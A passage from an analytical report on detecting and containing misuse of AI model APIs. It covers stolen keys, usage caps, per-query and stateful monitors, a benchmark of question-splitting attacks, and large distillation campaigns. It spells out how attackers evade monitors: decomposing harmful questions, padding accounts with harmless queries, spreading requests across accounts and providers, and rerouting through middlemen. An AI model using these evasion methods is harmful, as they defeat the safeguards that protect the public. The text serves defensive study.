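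Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a theft of more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. If the stolen access had been a single key limited to 1,000 calls an hour, the thief could have made at most 8,000 calls in that time, or 1.6% as many. (This assumes that the limit applies to any 60-minute period. If the count resets on the hour, an eight-hour theft that starts at half past spans parts of nine clock hours and could reach 9,000 calls.) The last column shows how many novice weapons projects each total could supply, at 5,400 prompts per project.

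| Limits in force | Most calls in eight hours | Projects supplied |
|---|---|---|
| None, at the rate in Google's case | 500,000 | 92 |
| 1,000 calls an hour | 8,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 calls an hour, plus a one-off burst of 50,000 | 58,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 calls an hour on each of 63 keys | 504,000 | 93 |
| No rate limit, but the key expires after an hour | 62,500 | 11 |

A limit on calls still lets the thief make each call enormous, so it works best alongside a limit on tokens or money. Morin discusses a startup whose bill went from $180 a month to $82,000 in two days, about $1,700 an hour. A hard cap of $500 would have ended that theft in under 20 minutes, if the provider had added up the charges immediately. Some thefts have gone past usage caps, and slow billing records are one possible reason. Roughly,

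loss = cap + spending per hour × hours of billing delay

With a six-hour delay, the startup would have lost about $10,750 despite the $500 cap. A hard cap also stops the customer's own software once the thief reaches it, so a separate cap for each project is safer than one cap for the whole company.

Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use a copy. A key that the customer replaces every seven days would still have worked throughout an eight-hour theft about 95% of the time, assuming the thief took it at a random moment. Anthropic's weekly rule therefore helps mainly against keys that someone finds or buys later. From 15 December 2026, the company will bar long-lived keys from Defense Access. It recommends that customers' systems prove their identity to get temporary credentials. Even a one-hour credential needs a rate limit, since the thief in CrowdStrike's case made nearly 200,000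 calls in two minutes.

Fishbein found 647 leaked keys in files that people had uploaded to a malware-scanning site, and only three still worked. That is weak evidence that providers have already solved this problem, because many of the files were old and providers may scan that site and revoke any keys they find. Unit 42's cases, in which resellers were using leaked credentials within minutes, are a better guide to what happens after a fresh theft.

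A network restriction makes an API key work only from IP addresses the customer has listed. This would have blocked most of the resale trade, because resellers send requests from their own servers. OpenAI requires such a list by default for API access to GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted security model. The restriction doesn't help when the attacker works from inside the victim's network, as the suspected criminal in Google's September case did with a team of AI agents.

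Narrow permissions limit what a credential can do. OpenAI keeps Daybreak off by default, and each key belongs to one project, so a key from another project can't use the loosened safeguards. The thieves who switched on AI services that their victims had never activated would have failed if the stolen credential had lacked permission to activate services.

### How limits fail, and what the logs show

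Thieves can use several keys at once. In the table, 63 keys that each stay within the limit supply as many calls as one unlimited key. If all the keys belong to one company, traffic on each key looks normal in its logs, but the total jumps, and many of the keys are often used from the same few addresses. A second limit on the company's total use solves this. If the keys belong to 63 companies, no victim sees anything odd, and only the provider can connect the accounts by their behaviour.

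An intruder with administrator rights can raise the cap. The log then shows a new key, a higher spending limit or a disabled alert, followed by a surge in use. If the intruder has also turned off logging, the request log has a gap while charges keep rising. Gridinsoft's *AI Token Jacking* therefore recommends saving sign-in events and changes to keys and spending limits along with the usage and billing records. To counter unauthorized increases, the provider could notify a second person as soon as a higher cap is requested and wait 24 hours before applying it. The eight-hour theft would have ended before the higher cap took effect.

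Some harmful tasks never come near a usage limit. The novice's 60 prompts a day average 2.5 an hour, so a limit of 1,000 an hour is 400 times the novice's rate. Lowering it enough to stop the novice would make the service useless to almost everyone else. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per simulated network, a spending cap of $1,000 a day would still allow five break-ins. In both cases the request counts and bills look ordinary, and only the content of the requests could reveal the problem.

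Honest customers sometimes need to send far more requests than usual. A company that processes a year of documents overnight may send 50,000 requests and then none for a month. If the job exceeds the account's limit, the rejected requests come from the customer's usual key and addresses, and no one has recently changed the account's settings. Requests made with a stolen key would more often come from new addresses or go to a model the customer has never used. The provider can allow a burst for one night and then restore the old limit automatically. If it leaves the burst allowance in place all year, a thief who uses the key in a quiet month can make 58,000 calls in eight hours instead of 8,000.

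## Monitoring across queries and accounts, and cutting off misuse

To find an attacker who stays within every usage limit, a provider has to look at what the requests contain and how they fit together. It can judge each exchange alone, all the activity on one account, or the combined traffic of several accounts that seem to belong to one operation. A wider view can reveal misuse that a narrower one misses, but it requires the provider to keep more information about its customers.

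### One query at a time

Suppose a service handles 10 million queries a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones. It will produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. If a person needs three minutes to check each flag, checking a day's flags takes about 500 hours.

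This detector would not be unusually bad. The newest classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.05% of real requests, which would be 5,000 a day on this service. Malicious queries are so rare that even a tiny error rate on honest traffic produces far more false flags than true ones. A flag this unreliable may justify refusing one answer, because an honest user can usually rephrase the question, but it doesn't justify closing an account or calling the police.

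### Counting flags on an account

Several flags on one account are much stronger evidence. Suppose every account sends 20 queries a day, so the service has 500,000 active accounts and the 100 malicious queries come from five of them. The provider investigates an account once it has three flags. If p is the chance that the detector flags any one query, then

chance of three or more flags = 1 − (1 − p)^20 − 20p(1 − p)^19 − 190p²(1 − p)^18

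Even if the detector catches only 50% of malicious queries, a malicious account has a 99.98% chance of reaching three flags. A harmless account, whose queries each have a 0.1% chance of being flagged, has about a one-in-a-million chance. The provider would find all five malicious accounts almost every day and wrongly investigate about one harmless account every two days. If the detector caught 20% of malicious queries, the provider would still find 79% of malicious accounts, but at 10% it would find only 32%.

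The rule needs a higher threshold for customers who send more queries. An honest customer with 2,000 queries a day has a 32% chance of collecting at least three false flags. To keep false alarms near one in a million for such accounts, the provider would have to wait for about 12 flags. An attacker can exploit this by adding 1,980 harmless queries to the 20 malicious ones, which would cost about $200 at ten cents each. The chance of detection then falls from almost 100% to about 57%.

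Spreading the queries across accounts works even better for the attacker. If 20 accounts each send one malicious query, no account can get three correct flags, so the rule finds none of them. The detector still flags about ten of the 20 queries, but those flags are hard to pick out from 10,000 false ones.

The provider can recover the pattern if it can link the accounts, for example through a shared payment card or nearly identical prompts sent at the same times. The table compares the three kinds of monitoring at a 50% catch rate.

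| What the provider judges | Attackers use 5 accounts | Attackers use 100 accounts | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single queries | Flags 50 of 100 queries | Flags 50 of 100 queries | About 10,000 queries |
| Accounts with three flags | Finds all five | Finds none | About half an account |
| Linked accounts with three flags between them | Finds all five | Finds all, if the links are right | Depends on the size of the groups |

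Linking accounts by weak evidence, such as a shared network address, can group many unrelated people together. A thousand students who share a university's address would send 20,000 queries a day and collect about 20 false flags between them, so a threshold of three flags would produce a false alarm every day. With a threshold of 40, only about one such group in 20,000 would be wrongly identified as malicious. But an attacker on that network whose 20 queries added ten flags would bring the total to only about 30 and escape notice.

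### Why flags come in clumps

These calculations assume that queries are flagged independently. That assumption fails when attackers reuse a jailbreak, because wording that gets past the detector once will probably get past it again. Suppose half of all jailbreaks always get past the detector and the rest never do. The average catch rate is still 50%, but the three-flag rule now finds half the malicious accounts instead of nearly all. If all five accounts use the same jailbreak, the provider finds either all of them or none.

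The novice in the threat model sends about 5,400 prompts over three months. If each prompt were flagged independently, a detector that caught 1% of them would produce 54 flags, ten times the number expected on an honest account of that size. But if the novice uses a jailbreak that the detector can't recognise, the malicious prompts may produce no flags at all, however many there are.

False alarms can also cluster in particular accounts. Suppose they all come from the 0.2% of harmless accounts whose owners work on subjects such as toxicology or malware, and the detector flags half of their queries. The average false-alarm rate is still 0.1%, but the three-flag rule would wrongly pick out about 1,000 accounts a day instead of one every two days. Providers can reduce this problem through vetted-access programmes, which identify customers with a good reason to ask about these subjects. To catch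 the jailbreaks that the detector misses, providers need signals that don't depend on the wording of queries, such as an account's age and payment method.

### Tests of a stateful monitor

Attackers can also avoid flags by splitting a harmful project into questions that each look harmless. A man who set off an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not directly how to build a bomb. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) discusses that case and tests whether a stateful monitor, which judges many queries together, can detect such attacks. The paper was released in June 2025 as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* and now also includes results for GPT-5.

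The researchers wanted questions that a safeguarded model would refuse and a weak model couldn't answer, since otherwise an attacker would have no reason to split the task. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, to make them more harmful. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, a Claude model refused it, and weaker models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates passed, which left 50 multiple-choice questions in biology. They made another 15 in cybersecurity.

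In the attack, a small open-weight model breaks each question into several harmless-looking ones, sends them to the strong model and works out an answer from the replies. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. Guessing would score about 25%. Splitting had a smaller advantage against models that refused less, and some jailbreaks beat it on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

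These results overstate what an attacker who already has a stronger model would gain. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger open-weight model, scored 68% alone, better than the small model did with GPT-5's help. With that help, Qwen2.5-72B scored 78%. Qwen3-235B, another large open-weight model, gained nothing from GPT-5. The gains were also smaller in cybersecurity, partly because the strong models refused fewer questions there.

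The researchers measured detection by the chance that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on split questions. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

A simple stateful monitor checks only an account's most recent queries, so an attacker can push the harmful ones out of view by sending enough harmless ones. Brown and colleagues' version keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from the account's whole history. A language model reads them together and classifies the user as malicious or not. Judging users rather than single prompts raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller Llama Guard.

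The next table gives the share of flags that were right when each detector was set to catch 90% of the harmful cases.

| Harmful share of an attacker's prompts | Judging single prompts | Stateful monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | Under 0.1% | 17.4% |

The stateful monitor remained effective as attackers added more harmless prompts. But it missed 10% of malicious users, and more than four in five of the users it flagged were harmless. The paper calls this share a false-positive rate, which could mislead readers into thinking the monitor flagged more than 80% of all harmless users.

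A real service would have a far smaller share of malicious users. If the suspicion scores of harmless and malicious users formed two bell curves of equal width, a monitor that scored 0.86 would have to flag about 40% of harmless users to catch 90% of malicious ones. On the service with 500,000 accounts, that would be 200,000 false alarms a day for four or five attackers. If the monitor flagged only 0.1% of harmless users, it would catch about 6% of the attackers.

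In other respects the test was harder than real traffic. Its harmless prompts came from WMDP, so its honest users resembled biosecurity researchers more than typical customers. A current model would also probably judge the prompts better than Llama-3-70B did, since the stronger judge improved more in the experiment. The idea looks sound, but these results are much too weak to support automatic bans.

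Few other measurements have been published. Brown and colleagues mention Clio, an Anthropic system that groups millions of conversations to find coordinated abuse, but note that it came without figures on how well it detects misuse. For their own monitor, they assume that the provider can trace all of an attacker's queries to one stable identity. They argue that switching accounts costs the attacker money and may leave a detectable pattern, but they didn't test this.

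### Copying models through thousands of accounts

The best evidence on linking accounts comes from cases where companies copied a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese developers that together made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

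That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. Sysdig's research put ordinary use at 500 to 1,000 or more calls per user a day, so many of these accounts may have looked unremarkable. The prompts often looked harmless too. Anthropic gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

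The accounts came from commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Anthropic connected the accounts through network addresses, request details, and signs of shared infrastructure. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. The accounts DeepSeek used also shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times. Details in the requests led Anthropic to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the campaign with the company's published product plans.

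Later disclosures described larger campaigns. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. Adding the two totals could count some exchanges twice because the periods overlap.

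In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on the copying campaigns. It names StepFun and Z.AI as well as the four developers that Anthropic had named, and dates the activity back to at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The developers spread their requests over the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms and middlemen that automatically disguise who is asking. If a provider blocks one route, software moves the traffic to another. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, adds that central systems choose the route based on which services are available and how much quota remains.

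The agencies recommend watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription suggests, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large business. A patient attacker could avoid all three by using more accounts and increasing usage slowly. The signs Anthropic used to connect accounts would be harder to remove, because the attacker would need separate payment methods, network addresses and schedules for thousands of accounts.

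The accused companies and the Chinese government have not accepted these findings. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three developers named in February had responded publicly. The Chinese embassy called a similar US accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has published its conclusions without the underlying records. But other providers have made similar reports. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google documented attempts against Gemini.

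These cases show that a provider can link thousands of accounts, but copying campaigns are unusually easy to notice. Training a model takes millions of answers on a few subjects, whereas the novice needs about 270. An operation that spread the novice's 60 prompts a day over 20 accounts would send only three from each, without the volume or repetition that exposed the copying. We also can't tell from these campaigns how many other networks the provider missed.

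RAND's *Model Extraction* warns that an attacker can practise jailbreaks on an imitation of a model before attacking the original, as a thief can with stolen weights. But the imitation has different weights, so a jailbreak that works on it may not work on the original.

### Cutting off the misuse

Closing compromised accounts one at a time does little against a large pool. If a reseller has 20,000 accounts and opens 100 new ones a day, a provider that closes 100 a day will never shrink the pool. Closing all the linked accounts together is more effective, but the provider needs time to identify them. If that takes ten days, up to 30 million more exchanges would get through at Alibaba's reported peak rate.

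How long a provider should watch misuse before acting depends on the harm. When someone is copying a model, each extra answer adds little harm, and watching can reveal the rest of the network of accounts. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and saw the company move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. During an attack on a hospital, waiting one more day could let the attack succeed. A provider can immediately cut off the account doing serious harm and keep mapping the accounts around it. If a key was stolen, the provider also has to warn the victim, who may need to remove other keys the thief created.

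The US agencies suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers instead of blocking them. The attacker then wastes effort on bad data and may not realise that the provider has noticed. However, the advisory also reports that the Chinese developers check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. Changing the answers would be dangerous when the evidence of misuse is weak, because an honest customer would receive wrong answers with no warning. A wrongly flagged pharmacist who received an error message would at least know to look elsewhere.

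After a jailbreak, the provider has to close the account, patch the flaw, and test the patch on reworded versions of the jailbreak. It can then run the improved detector over past logs to find everyone who used the jailbreak before, but it needs to stop any scheduled deletion of those logs first. A shared jailbreak helps the defender in this search because its structure may connect accounts that have no payment method or address in common.

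How long the provider keeps its logs also determines how much of the misuse it can reconstruct. If it keeps them for 30 days and discovers a three-month weapons project on the last day, it can recover only about 1,800 of the project's 5,400 prompts. It wouldn't know whether the attacker had received the most dangerous answers in the first two months.

Published response times mostly measure something other than the full containment time.

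| Case | Published time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked account seen by CrowdStrike | 2 minutes | Heavy use before throttling slowed it |
| Google's 500,000-call theft | Under 8 hours | How long the calls lasted |
| Espionage campaign using Claude Code | 10 days | Anthropic's investigation after detection, with bans along the way |
| Alibaba's copying | At least from April into July | Traffic in Anthropic's two disclosures |

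The Alibaba case is the most discouraging. Anthropic reported the campaign to senators in June and was still attributing traffic to the company in July, though Anthropic may have closed many accounts in the meantime. Identifying the organisation behind a network evidently doesn't stop it from getting new accounts.

None of these figures gives a typical containment time. To measure one, a provider would have to record when the misuse began, when it first had enough evidence to notice, when it acted, and when the last linked account stopped working. A long gap between the first two times suggests that the monitor is too weak, and long gaps after that suggest slow staff.

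### Warning others and reporting

An attacker can spread queries across providers as well as accounts. Suppose the 20 malicious queries go to five providers, four to each, and every provider has a detector with a 50% catch rate. Each provider then has only a 31% chance of seeing at least three flags, compared with almost 100% if it received all 20 queries. Even if one provider sees three, the attacker can continue with the other four. If the providers could combine their flags, the chance of seeing at least three would again be almost 100%.

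Anthropic says it shares technical indicators, which can include network addresses and other traces of an operation, with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. The US agencies want providers, cloud platforms and middlemen to compare their activity, since a middleman may know which customer sent a request when the model's provider doesn't. Sharing the text of a working jailbreak is riskier, because a leak would give it to more attackers. A provider could first share a description of the jailbreak or a detector for it, and give the full text only to companies that need to test a patch.

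Government can help by sharing what it learns from intelligence. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House planned to share the tactics behind copying campaigns with American AI companies. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the plan will worry China's developers. The information could still help a provider recognise a network it had missed.

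California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, and jailbreaks and stolen keys don't count by themselves. A provider could therefore discover a universal jailbreak and close 100 accounts without having to report anything under that law, unless the misuse had caused catastrophic harm.

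The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights. These deadlines start when the provider learns of the incident, so a provider with poor monitoring could meet them and still report months after the misuse began.

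In the United States, companies can also report incidents voluntarily to the FBI or CISA. In an October 2026 advisory about Chinese hacking, *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools*, the FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK ask for the date, time and place of an incident, the type of activity, the equipment, the number of people affected and a contact person. For a compromised model, investigators would also need the affected account identifiers, the model version and the relevant logs.

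### Privacy and deleted records

Monitoring across accounts also puts honest customers' privacy at risk. Anthropic used details attached to ordinary requests to trace accounts to named researchers, and a provider could identify a journalist or a whistleblower in the same way. A shared network address is weak evidence that any particular user is misusing the model. People in a country with heavy surveillance may all use the same privacy service, so a provider that treated the address alone as proof would block them all.

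Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers after processing them. A detector that checks each exchange as it happens can still work, and so can the three-flag rule if the contract lets the provider keep a count of flags without the text. But the provider can't search old conversations for a newly discovered jailbreak, and it may have no text to show a customer who disputes a ban.

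A stateful monitor must store more than a count. Brown and colleagues' version stores at most 30 prompts per account, far less than a full history, but it selects the most suspicious ones. For a hospital or a security company, those could be its most sensitive prompts. The provider could instead store a fingerprint of each prompt, a short code calculated from the text. That would reveal exact copies on other accounts without keeping the words, but even a small rewording would completely change an ordinary fingerprint.

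The customer can do some of the monitoring itself. A company with 10,000 employees may appear to the provider as one account, so the provider counts all their flags together and can't tell which employee triggered them. If the company sends a random identifier for each employee with their requests, the provider can count flags by person without learning any names. When the flags for one identifier reach the threshold, the provider can alert the company, which can look up the employee and check its own logs. This fails if the company is a reseller that profits from the misuse, because it can invent a new identifier for every request.

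A provider can also make record retention a condition of access to its most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, for example, requires 30 days of retention by default for Mythos customers. An attacker who wants to avoid that condition must jailbreak the public version or use another model. Thirty days would cover most key thefts, but not a project that lasts three months. A longer period would help with slow projects, but it would also give anyone who broke into the provider's records more to steal.
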